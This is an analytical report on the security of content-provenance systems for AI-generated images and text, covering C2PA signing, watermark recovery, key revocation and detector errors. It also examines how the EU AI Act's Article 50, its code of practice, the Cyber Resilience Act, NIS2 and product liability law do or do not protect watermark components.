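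Logs help the supplier notice such behaviour, but they can also expose what users are investigating. A newspaper, for example, may not want anyone to keep a copy of an unpublished photograph. Storing only a cryptographic hash would protect the picture, but slightly different versions would have unrelated hashes, so the supplier could not see that somebody was testing variations of it. Fingerprints would reveal the similarity, but Kazempourradi and colleagues cite research that reconstructed recognisable images from three widely known kinds of fingerprint. The supplier could delete its logs after a short time, but it would then miss slower attacks.

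The supplier faces a similar choice about how much detail to give in each answer. A plain yes or no reveals less about the detector than a numerical score, but researchers need scores to measure its accuracy properly. The supplier could give scores to approved laboratories and yes-or-no answers to everyone else, but it would still decide who may examine its product.

Signed metadata avoids this conflict because checking it requires no secret, so anyone can do it on their own device.

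### C2PA's certificates and conformance programme

With public checking, users rely on the trustworthiness of the signer rather than the detector. Checking software traces the signer's certificate, which links a public key to an identity, to an authority on the C2PA Trust List. C2PA introduced an official list with version 2.0 of its specification in January 2024 and maintained it internally before making it part of a public conformance programme. Any certificate authority that meets the published requirements can join the programme.

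Until the end of 2025, developers could buy a certificate from any authority and apply for a place on an interim list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*. Products that join the new programme need a certificate from an authority on the official list.

The C2PA conformance programme covers products that sign metadata, products that check it, and certificate authorities. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, an app maker that applies must sign a legal agreement, submit diagrams and documents, and answer questions from the programme's staff. The app maker must also describe how it creates and stores its keys and how it guards against misuse and faulty settings. The listed steps do not include an independent attempt to break into the product. C2PA publishes the names of the products that pass.

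Signing products can reach one of two assurance levels, which indicate how confident others can be that a signed claim reflects the product's intended behaviour. Level 2 requires stricter controls, including protection in hardware, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate company SSL.com. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* reports that Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach level 2. The certificate records the level, so checking software can read it. A copy of a product may have a lower level than the product's maximum, for example because it runs on a device with weaker hardware.

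A place on the list shows that C2PA accepted the evidence about how a product handles signed metadata, but not whether the product's watermark survives cropping or its embedder is intact.

### Expiry and revocation

C2PA distinguishes three results for a signed record. A well-formed record has the right structure. A valid one also has a correct signature and passes the other technical checks, and a trusted one also has a certificate that leads back to an accepted authority. Users can add their own authorities, so a newspaper's software might report a photograph signed with the paper's internal certificate as trusted while a reader's software reports it only as valid, without either program being faulty.

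A signature can remain valid after its certificate expires if an independent service has certified the time of signing. If the app maker omits this time-stamp, its cards stop being valid when the certificate expires. C2PA's rules do not require anyone to check whether a time-stamp service's own certificate has been revoked.

If a signing key leaks, the authority that issued its certificate can revoke it. C2PA recommends that signing software request the certificate's current status from the authority and attach the response to the file. Checking software can also query the authority directly, but this is optional because the query could reveal which file someone is examining. Software that skips the query adds a note to its result instead of reporting a failure. This explains how pictures signed with Nikon's revoked certificates could still pass.

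Revocation works best when the owner notices the theft of a key quickly. Suppose a thief copies the app maker's key on 1 June and the authority revokes the certificate on 10 June. Genuine cards from May can remain valid if each has a time-stamp and an attached answer showing that the certificate was good when the app maker signed the card. Forgeries from the first nine days of June can pass in the same way.

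### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature protects a record from changes but does not make it true. Under C2PA, the signer is responsible only for statements it makes itself, not for those it merely collects, such as text a user typed in. If a photograph's ordinary metadata contains a location, the signature may protect the location from changes even though the signer never vouched for it.

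A record with a valid signature can falsely claim that a picture carries a watermark. When a watermark links a picture to its record, the checking software must confirm that the record contains an entry describing the link, but it does not have to run the watermark detector. If an app maker's embedder failed while its signing software kept working, every picture the app produced during the failure could carry a valid signature and a false statement that it was watermarked.

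### How a watermark leads back to lost metadata

To create a soft binding, the app maker puts an identifier in the card's watermark, writes the same identifier in the signed record and stores a copy of the record in an online repository. It has to add the watermark before signing, because changing the pixels afterwards would break the signature's link to the file.

When a social network strips the metadata, a reader's software can detect the watermark, extract the identifier and send it to the repository. C2PA defines a standard interface for this request. The repository returns the identifiers of any matching records, up to ten by default, and the software downloads the record it needs. Recovery therefore depends on a detector that recognises this type of watermark and on a repository that is still running. If the company that runs the repository closes, the software may be unable to recover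 the record even if the watermark is intact.

C2PA also maintains a list of methods that software can use for soft bindings. In September 2026, it contained 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints, according to Kazempourradi and colleagues. The specification recommends choosing a method from this list but does not require it. It forbids using a soft binding as the exact link between a signature and a file.

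### When the signature and the watermark disagree

Suppose a picture carries a record with a valid camera signature, but its watermark leads to another record that lists the greeting-card app as the picture's generator. C2PA gives neither record automatic priority. The software can show both, and the reader has to decide which signer to believe. Somebody may have replaced the card's original record with a false one, a case that C2PA's guidance describes. Both records may also be true if a photographer used the app to change part of a real photograph.

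An attacker could replace the watermark with one that leads to their own record, which would carry their signature. An attacker might also copy a genuine watermark onto an unrelated picture. To catch this copying, C2PA suggests storing a fingerprint of the original picture in the record and comparing it with the picture being checked. This check is less useful for large crops and screenshots, because their fingerprints often don't match the original's.

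Detector errors can also produce a conflict. Suppose a platform receives a million pictures with valid camera signatures, of which 1,000 are watermarked AI pictures. A detector with a true positive rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 970 of the AI pictures and 999 of the real photographs. About half of the apparent conflicts would be false alarms, so the platform should investigate a conflict before it labels the picture as fake.

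The opposite conflict can help the app maker find faults in its own system. Suppose a card's signature is valid and its record lists a watermark, but the detector finds nothing. If the signature covers all the image data, the picture has not changed since the app maker signed it, so later cropping or compression cannot explain the result. In Google's tests, the partner version of SynthID recognised 100.00% of unaltered images. With a watermark that reliable, even a few misses among signed, unaltered cards would suggest a problem with the embedder, the key or the detector. The app maker could run this test on every card before sending it to the customer.

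## What European Union marking rules require of each stage

European Union law requires the greeting-card app to put a machine-readable mark on its pictures and to give people a way to check for it. The law leaves the app maker to choose and protect most of the parts that do this. The detailed code of practice that accompanies the law singles out only one kind of key for protection, the private keys that sign metadata, and has no matching clause for watermark keys, embedders or image encoders.

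### The duty and the companies that owe it

The binding rule is Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must also be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost of implementation and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

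Two other documents explain how to comply. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, published in June 2026, lists voluntary measures for companies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

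Recital 133, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proofs of origin, logs and fingerprints as examples of suitable techniques, alone or in combination. The Act therefore does not require a watermark specifically, but providers must both mark their output and offer a means of detecting the mark.

A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In the greeting-card case this is the app maker, even though it trained nothing. The firm that developed the image model has no duty under Article 50(2) if it supplied only a model, and neither does the watermark supplier. The whole duty therefore falls on the company that probably knows least about how the components work. In a similar example from the European Commission, someone makes a deepfake for a personal Christmas card.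 The provider of the AI system has to mark the deepfake, but the person making the card does not have to label it.

That second duty, to label content visibly, applies to deployers, who use an AI system under their own authority for non-personal purposes. Article 50(4) requires them to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. An online platform that only passes on other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks, but Article 50 doesn't require them to, so its obligations don't cover the stage where files often lose their metadata.

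Some output needs no mark, including source code, very short text and messages that only machines read. Providers could hardly meet a requirement to mark source code, since the public SynthID-Text detector did little better than chance on it. The guidelines also count AI translation as a minor edit that needs no mark. Claude's translations carry Anthropic's watermark anyway, so a watermark in a text does not show that the law required one.

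### Open-weight models

The marking duty also applies to open-source AI systems. A free program that generates pictures as soon as someone installs it is an AI system, so its publisher has to mark the output. Article 50 does not cover a model's files or a separate component, such as an image encoder, published on its own, although the European Commission encourages publishers of these to build in marking where they can.

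If the app maker builds its card app on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the app maker becomes the provider and has to make sure the pictures carry a mark. If a hobbyist runs the same model at home, it is hard to say who would have to mark the pictures. The publisher supplied only a model, the deployer rules do not apply to private use, and the hobbyist controls the software that would add the watermark.

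The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that it classes as a systemic risk. The guidelines suggest that marking built into such a model may, "where appropriate", count towards the developer's duty to reduce that risk. A regulator could use this to argue that the developer should add a watermark, but it is not a clear rule.

### How good the marking has to be

The guidelines define all four quality requirements for marking and detection as a combined solution. The solution is effective if it detects the provider's marks and lets people tell the provider's AI content from other content. It is reliable if it does so accurately in normal conditions, and robust if it stays accurate after everyday changes and deliberate attacks. It is interoperable if detection works across different companies' systems.

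"Technically feasible" is an objective limit. The app maker does not have to use a method that nobody has finished developing, and "state of the art" means accepted good practice, not the latest experiment. Public-key watermarks for images and checking each picture with a second encoder are therefore probably outside the duty for now. A small app maker can point to the cost of a method, but it cannot excuse itself by saying that it lacks the engineers to do what the rest of the industry does. Zhang and colleagues proved that enough rewriting can remove any watermark under certain conditions, but this does not put every provider in breach, because the duty covers only what is technically feasible.

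None of the four definitions mentions whether components are intact, but a damaged component can leave a provider meeting none of them. Suppose somebody replaces the image encoder in the watermark supplier's detector and the detector stops recognising the fox cards. Working encoders exist, so the app maker could hardly argue that reliable detection was infeasible. The app maker would probably be in breach even though the fault was the supplier's. The authorities can take its lack of negligence into account when they set a fine.

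A backdoor that makes the encoder miss only the pictures an attacker chose is a harder case. The app maker might argue that no established method would have exposed the tampering, as Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests. The guidelines do not cover this situation, and a court could decide it either way.

### When the duty began

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had amended the Act to extend the Article 50(2) deadline to 2 December 2026 for providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August.

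Nobody has to retroactively mark content generated before 2 August, and older systems could keep producing unmarked content during the four-month transition. An unmarked picture found online today is therefore weak evidence of a breach unless the investigator can establish when it was made and with which system.

The European Commission (2026) approved the content of its transparency guidelines on 20 July and stated that they would apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages. By 5 November, its page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered more than twenty translations.

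### The legal weight of the code

In the code of practice, Bontcheva and colleagues use "will" for measures signatories must carry out, and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. A company can sign the section for providers, the section for deployers or both, but according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), it cannot pick individual commitments. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate for showing compliance.

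The code itself includes a warning that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the European Union stated in the July regulation that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission is therefore a little generous when it advertises signing as a "legally certain" route. Regulators will mainly check whether a signatory has kept to the code, and they may reduce a fine if it has. A company that does not sign has to show by other means that its marking is good enough, for instance by comparing its measures with the code's, and it can expect more requests for information.

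### Marks on the content

No single kind of mark currently meets all four requirements for most content, so signatories commit to using both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark on images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs. Plain text that users copy from a chatbot cannot hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark. A company may use a different technique, even a single one, if it can prove to the authorities that the result is at least as good.

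The metadata must record whether AI generated or altered the content, and the provider must sign and, where possible, timestamp it. In the code's clearest rule on protecting a component, signatories promise to ensure the "secure usage of the signing certificates and the confidentiality of the associated private keys". This covers both theft of the key and misuse of a certificate that its owner still holds. Misuse of this kind is roughly what happened when a Nikon camera signed a picture it had not taken.

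The rule has an exception for cases where the deployment "does not permit the secure handling or provisioning of the key", such as software that runs on the user's own device. The *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, March 2026) contained the same rule without the exception. The exception makes practical sense because an app that creates pictures on a customer's computer may have to keep the signing key there too, where the customer can get to it. But under the final code, the content should still be signed in that case. A reader could then see two valid signatures, one made with a well-guarded key and one with a key that any skilled user could copy. C2PA's assurance levels can show the difference, but the code's measures set no minimum level.

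The code accepts watermarks added to finished pictures as well as those added during generation. Text longer than 200 tokens must carry a watermark, although Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that it may be less reliable than in very long text. At 200 tokens, the public SynthID-Text detector missed most marked passages. The code does not cover who may hold the watermark key, how often to change it or what to do if somebody steals it.

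Fingerprints and logs are optional and cannot replace the two layers. Under the guidelines, the duty concerns how the content was made, not who made it, and providers should not process information about the creator to meet it. If the app maker put a customer number in the watermark, it would go beyond Article 50 and would need a separate justification under data protection law.

Signatories also promise to make their best efforts to preserve existing metadata. If a customer uploads a photograph with signed metadata and asks the app to add a fox, the app should keep that metadata where it can recognise the format, unless it has a legitimate reason to change it. Signatories make no equivalent promise for watermarks, so if the photograph carries another company's watermark, the image model could destroy it while adding the fox without the app maker breaking this commitment.

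Under the remaining commitments on removal, signatories must forbid users to strip or tamper with metadata or, for open-source releases, advise against it in the documentation. They also agree not to sell or promote tools designed to get around the marks.

### Checking the marks

Each kind of mark needs a matching means of detection, which a signatory can provide by publishing a specification, distributing software or running an online service. The general public must be able to check any content it may see, normally free of charge. Detectors for watermarks in plain text are an exception. They make more mistakes, so a signatory may restrict them to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and regulators, as Anthropic does.

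Article 50(5) requires people to receive the information clearly and no later than their first exposure to the content. For machine-readable marks, the European Commission takes "first exposure" to mean the moment when someone decides to verify a picture and opens the detector. This reading makes the duty workable, since people cannot perceive these marks without a detector, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of the words. Someone who looks at a marked picture and never checks it receives no information.

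The code's list of mostly privacy-related rules includes two on the security of detectors. Both apply to software or services that require users to upload content, so a detector that runs entirely on the user's device falls outside them. The first calls for safeguards to protect the "confidentiality, integrity, availability, and resilience of the detection service". An intruder who raised the detection threshold or swapped the image encoder, for example, would damage the service's integrity. The second calls for good cybersecurity practice in controlling access to the detector when uncontrolled access could weaken the watermark.

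Other rules on detection make attacks harder to notice. A signatory must delete each submitted picture as soon as it has been checked, but may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to prevent abuse. It is unclear whether minimal data includes fingerprints, which would help an operator spot this kind of probing. Bontcheva and colleagues also encourage limits on the number of queries, yet they promise the media, researchers, civil society groups and several others free access "without any restriction on the volume of requests". An attacker who took over a newspaper's account could therefore query the detector without limit.

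On request, users can download a signed result that contains a hash of the content, the time and an identifier for the detector. But the code doesn't require the result to include the detector's version or threshold. If the supplier used a faulty encoder for a week, the signed results from that week might look no different from the others.

Results must also indicate, where feasible, whether they are based on metadata, a watermark or an analysis of the content's appearance. That would address a weakness of the Gemini app, which can mix a watermark check with the language model's judgement.

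A signatory that replaces its detector must make sure the new one still finds old marks. This protects cards already in circulation, but it causes a problem if a watermark key is stolen. The supplier may then have to choose between rejecting genuine cards and accepting forgeries, and the code has no rule for making that choice. A signatory that closes down must hand its detector to the authorities, but only if it developed the detector itself. The greeting-card app maker did not, so if the watermark supplier went bankrupt without having signed the code, nobody would have committed to handing over the detector.

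### Robustness and testing

Marks should survive a demanding list of changes, including compression, screenshots, cropping, rotation, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, printing and scanning, and filming a screen. Some of these have already defeated systems in use, as cropping did in Reuters' test of Meta's detector.

However, the code sets no pass mark for any of them. It calls for signatories to measure error rates on varied content and to match the state of the art, but gives no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate. Before acting on a result like Meta's, a regulator would have to establish what a good detector should have achieved on pictures cropped that heavily.

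Signatories must also assess how well their marks withstand attackers who try to copy, remove or change them, or to regenerate the content. They choose which attacks to consider based on what is plausible for their type of content. The code's examples all involve attacks on the marks. A signatory could also count a tampered component as a plausible threat, but the code contains no instruction to do so.

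A company has to test its marking and detection before it puts a system on the market and "regularly thereafter". The rules set no fixed interval and don't require a new test whenever a component changes. The company can use outside experts but doesn't have to. The tests should reflect real-world use, which helps find weak watermarks but is nearly useless against a backdoor.

Under another provision, signatories have to meet the quality requirements with all their marks combined rather than with each one, which could hide the complete failure of one mark. Suppose the app maker tests 1,000 unaltered cards after the image encoder has stopped working. The signed metadata is still in place, so the combined detector identifies all 1,000 as AI-generated. The failure appears only if the tester removes the metadata or examines the watermark results separately. A test with screenshots, which lack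 the metadata, would reveal it if someone ran that test after the encoder failed.

The code requires little documentation. Signatories keep an up-to-date, "high-level" description of how they have carried out the measures, and show it to regulators who give reasons for asking. The code does not require a list of components, their hashes or the dates of version changes.

### Making detectors work together by February 2027

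Signed metadata already has common standards, but watermarks do not, so people still have to try the companies' detectors one by one. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to adopt at least one of these solutions:

- a standard access method that can send a query to the right detectors;
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use;
- a detector that several signatories share and others can join;
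- another arrangement that works comparably well.

Each of these adds something new to protect. Anyone has to be able to read a signpost, and in the March draft Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledged that such a public mark "cannot provide security guarantees". If somebody changed the signpost on a fox card, a reader's software might consult the wrong detector and find nothing, even though the real watermark was intact. The draft would have made a public mark compulsory for images, audio and video. The final code makes it one option among several and calls for safeguards against misuse, but does not specify them. A shared detector avoids the signpost, but a single fault in it could affect every company that uses it.

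In the long run, the European Commission wants detectors that follow a public standard, work for every provider's content and can run on the user's own device. Most current watermarks conflict with this goal because anyone who holds the detection key can usually forge the mark too, and public-key designs for images are not yet practical. Until that changes, companies will have to choose between letting anyone check for the mark and keeping their keys secret. The guidelines allow them to keep their own detectors for now.

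### Which components the code protects

| Component | What signatories commit to | What the code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signing certificates and private keys | Secure use and confidentiality | Cases where secure handling is impossible, such as some software on users' devices |
| Watermark keys | Nothing specific; controlling access to the detector may protect them indirectly | Storage, replacement and what to do after a theft |
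| Embedder | Nothing specific; the output must carry a watermark that works | Where the file came from and whether anyone has altered it |
| Image encoder | Nothing specific; covered only as part of an online detector | Tampering before delivery, and copies on users' devices |
| Detector | Integrity and availability of the service, and controlled access, if users upload content | Detectors that run locally, and records of versions and thresholds |

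One argument for defining the duty by results is that Article 50 covers everything from chatbots to music generators, and a rule about image encoders would make no sense for most of them. Such a duty also lets companies change their methods without waiting for a new law. But the code explicitly protects signing keys, which are also a technical detail, and a stolen watermark key can do similar damage and is harder to replace.

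### When a company buys its marking from someone else

The guidelines and the code both allow the app maker to rely on a watermark that the model firm built in or that a specialist supplies, but the app maker stays responsible under both. If the supplier hosts the detector, the app maker must ensure that the detector meets the legal requirements and presents its results clearly.

In March, Bontcheva and colleagues proposed allowing the use of a third party's marking only if the supplier adhered to the code and demonstrated to the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and the national authorities that its product complied. The final version dropped both conditions. Suppliers and model developers may still sign the code voluntarily, but signatories can buy from those that have not.

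The conditions would have caused difficulties, because many open-source tools have no company behind them that could sign, and a small app maker might have had only a few approved suppliers to choose from. But dropping the conditions removed the only point at which a regulator would routinely have examined a watermark supplier before its customers came to depend on it.

The final code also lets a signatory use its supplier's documentation and test results. If an encoder's supplier has tampered with it, the app maker could therefore hold a complete set of records that all come from that supplier. Those records could be accurate and still not reveal a backdoor. The app maker could commission its own tests, but the code does not require it to.

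For high-risk systems, such as certain AI used in medical devices or recruitment, the AI Act does regulate relations with suppliers. Article 25 requires the provider of such a system to make a written agreement with the firms that supply its models, tools and components, specifying what information, technical access and help the provider will get. These rules start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest, and generating pictures does not by itself make a system high-risk. So the greeting-card app maker has to negotiate any right to inspect the encoder, unless the cybersecurity or liability laws discussed in the next section help it.

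### Fines, regulators and signatories

A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, and in July the European Union extended this rule to slightly larger firms, known as small mid-caps. The most the app maker could pay is therefore €60,000 if its turnover is €2 million, while the limit for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million. The watermark supplier has no duty under Article 50(2), so it could not be fined under that provision for supplying a bad encoder.

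National market surveillance authorities supervise most providers, including the app maker. With some exceptions, the AI Office is solely responsible for two kinds of system, those built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or group, and those that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. A chatbot from the developer of its underlying model would usually be the first kind. Anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach can complain. A national authority can also ask the AI Office to look into a company that the Office supervises, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act.

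By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). The provider section had 103 signatories and the deployer section 219, so 56 organisations had signed both. Provider signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. The list shows which organisations have committed to the code but includes no test results for their watermarks.

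The AI Office could find out more than the researchers and journalists who have tested these systems from outside. It can inspect a company's premises, copy its records, appoint independent auditors, and order the company to explain its systems and give access to them. If the company refuses, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. The Office can also order a company to retain documents, and these might show which encoder a detector was using when it missed a picture. They can show this only if the company recorded its versions, which neither Article 50 nor the code requires.

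## Whether European cybersecurity and liability law protects watermark components

The EU's general cybersecurity laws cover some watermark components for which the marking rules set no specific duties. For example, a company that sells a downloadable embedder will have to keep its technical documentation for at least ten years, and regulators will be able to fine it if the product is insecure. But those duties don't start until December 2027, and they probably don't apply to a detector used through a website. How these laws apply to watermark components is untested, so the conclusions below about particular components are interpretations unless they quote a rule.

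| Law | Who has the duty | What they must secure | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected hardware and downloadable software | The product, its components and the server software it depends on | Reporting from 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | Their own networks and systems, including risks from suppliers | National laws due since October 2024 |
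| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The AI system | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model and its physical infrastructure | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers of products and components | Nothing in advance; they pay for certain harm that defects cause | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

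### Downloaded products and the servers behind them

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products with digital elements. It defines these as "a software or hardware product and its remote data processing solutions", including components sold separately. Remote data processing means software that runs at a distance, was designed by or for the manufacturer, and is necessary for the product to perform one of its functions.

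The European Commission adopted non-binding guidance on the Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an app installed on a phone is a product under that guidance, but a web application used only through a browser normally is not. The Act therefore also covers the app maker's own server software that generates the greeting cards if customers install the app, but does not cover the same software if they use a website instead.

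Because the watermark supplier sells its embedder to the app maker, which runs it on its own machines, the embedder is a separately sold component and the supplier is a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, by contrast, the supplier has no obligations. The embedder must be reasonably secure for the risks involved and have no "known exploitable vulnerabilities" when it goes on sale, according to the annex reproduced by the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. The supplier must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. The maximum fine for breaching these Cyber Resilience Act requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

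The duties change if the supplier hosts the embedder and the app sends each picture to it. A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) treated a ready-made online service much like a bought-in component. The app maker would have to assess the service's risks, but the supplier would have no manufacturer's duties for it. Whether watermarking is one of the app's functions is also debatable, since the app can make cards without it. But the draft counted functions that support a product's overall performance, and a company legally required to mark its pictures would struggle to argue that marking is incidental.

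The image encoder is a harder case because it consists mostly of numbers. The Act defines software as the part of an information system "which consists of computer code". In the draft, the European Commission explained that computer code generally means instructions a processor can execute directly or source code in a programming language. A neural network's parameters are neither. If the model firm sells the encoder with the program that runs it, a regulator would probably treat the two as one product. If the firm supplies only the parameter file and the app maker runs it with someone else's library, the firm could argue that it has not supplied software.

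From December 2027, the Act will protect detectors that run on the user's own device, such as one a newspaper installs on its computers, because these are products. The security rules in the code of practice leave them out. A newspaper that uses a detector through the supplier's website has not bought a product.

Software that issues digital certificates is on the Act's list of important products, which face stricter checks before sale. Watermarking tools are not on the list, so the supplier can normally assess its own embedder's compliance. As in the code of practice, the components behind signed metadata get more attention than those behind watermarks.

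Many embedders may also avoid the main requirements for years. A product on the market before 11 December 2027 must meet them only if it is substantially modified afterwards. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance treats later downloads of a software version as copies of something already on the market. A supplier could therefore release an embedder in November 2027 and still be selling it in 2030, with only minor updates, without meeting the requirements. For hardware, each unit counts separately, so a camera that first goes on sale in 2028 must comply even if the manufacturer designed the model years earlier.

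### Free and open-source components

Volunteers who publish an embedder as open-source software and make no money from it have no duties as manufacturers. They would have those duties if they charged for it or required users to hand over personal data for purposes unrelated to security or compatibility. A company that offers both a free and a paid version is a manufacturer for the paid one and, as Orrick notes, an open-source "steward" for the free one. Stewards have lighter duties, and regulators cannot fine them. A model-sharing site does not become a distributor merely by hosting files.

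An open-weight model may not count as open source under the Act, which requires openly shared source code and a licence that gives users all the rights they need to use, modify and redistribute the software. Some model licences forbid particular uses, and publishers often withhold the training code. It is unsettled whether an image encoder released on such terms would qualify. If it did not, a company that gave the encoder away to promote its business might have the full duties of a manufacturer.

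### What manufacturers must already report

The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on sale (Jones Day, 2026). A manufacturer must warn a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its product. It must do the same after a severe incident, such as one that damages the product's ability to protect the "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of sensitive or important data or functions". It must then send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report later.

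Theft of a watermark key from a downloadable embedder would probably count as a severe incident, because the key is sensitive data. If so, the supplier already has to report the theft and tell affected users, neither of which the code of practice specifically requires. But these users are the companies and people who use the embedder, and may not include a newspaper that checks cards for the watermark, although it most needs to know that forgeries are possible. Regulators cannot fine micro and small companies for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline.

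A flaw that only a well-meaning researcher has used does not trigger the duty to report active exploitation. The photographer who got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture was demonstrating a problem, so his discovery would probably not have required a report under that duty, even if the rules had applied in 2025.

### NIS2 and the companies that host and carry content

The NIS2 Directive applies to organisations in listed sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. According to the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 covers "cloud computing services and cloud service models, such as Software as a Service", if the provider is at least medium-sized. In practice, that means 50 or more staff, or both turnover and total assets above €10 million.

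A large cloud company that stores the app maker's watermark keys therefore has to manage its cybersecurity risks. The watermark supplier's hosted detector is arguably software as a service too, but a supplier with 30 employees and a turnover of €4 million would normally be too small for NIS2 to apply. If people use the detector only through a website, neither NIS2 nor the Cyber Resilience Act would impose security duties on the supplier.

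Detailed NIS2 rules also cover social networks, search engines and content delivery networks, which carry much of the marked content online, and trust service providers, which can include companies that issue certificates. These organisations must secure the systems they use to provide their services. NIS2 gives no obvious ground for objecting if a social network routinely strips metadata from every upload, because its systems are working as intended.

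NIS2 may help indirectly because the organisations it covers must consider risks from their suppliers. A social network that buys a detector could demand signed model files, an outside audit and prompt notice of changes. The greeting-card app maker would benefit only if its supplier also had customers that made these demands and applied the same standards to everyone. Newspapers are not a listed sector, so NIS2 does not generally require them to demand these protections.

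### Articles 15 and 55 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to describing a tampered encoder. It requires high-risk AI systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also calls for measures, where appropriate, against manipulated training data and tampering with "pre-trained components used in training". An image encoder that only helps a detector read finished pictures is not used in training, but it could still fall under "model flaws", the last item on the same list.

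The larger obstacle is that Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, and a greeting-card generator is not one. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the July amendment moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The 2027 deadline applies to listed uses such as recruitment, and the 2028 deadline applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A detector might be high-risk under the AI Act even though the generator is not. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps police judge the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations, which could describe a detector that checks whether a photograph is AI-generated. However, the European Commission's 2021 proposal had a separate entry for deepfake detection by police, and lawmakers removed it, so a supplier could argue that they meant to exclude such tools. A text detector that simply averages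 scores might not be an AI system at all, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output.

Even high-risk AI systems may satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act. A product covered by both laws is deemed to meet those requirements, set out in Article 15 of the AI Act, if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and has a declaration showing the necessary level of protection.

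Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, far more than image models such as Stable Diffusion needed. The duty may help protect a large language model's files from theft or alteration. It less clearly covers the sampling software that adds a text watermark, because a provider can change that software without touching the model. Article 55 probably does not cover a separate embedder or detector.

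### Liability for defective components

The European Union's revised *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain damage even if they were not at fault. A product is defective if it does not provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products remain covered by a 1985 directive that does not mention software.

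The new product liability directive covers more kinds of component than the Cyber Resilience Act. The privacy professionals' association IAPP (2024) lists software as a service, AI systems and intangible components among the products the directive covers, so a hosted detector counts. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* adds connected digital services that affect a product's safety, which might include a key service. The directive excludes non-commercial open-source software, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the software.

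It covers a much narrower range of damage. Only natural persons can claim, so a newspaper company that prints a fake cannot. They can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or loss of private data. A photographer who loses work because somebody forged a watermark on a genuine picture cannot claim for the lost income. The photographer might have a claim if the resulting accusation caused diagnosed depression, but would have to show that a defect in the embedder or detector caused the harm.

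If a claim is plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose evidence, which might include records showing which encoder its detector was using on a particular day. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. This gives suppliers a reason to keep these records, although the directive does not require them to.

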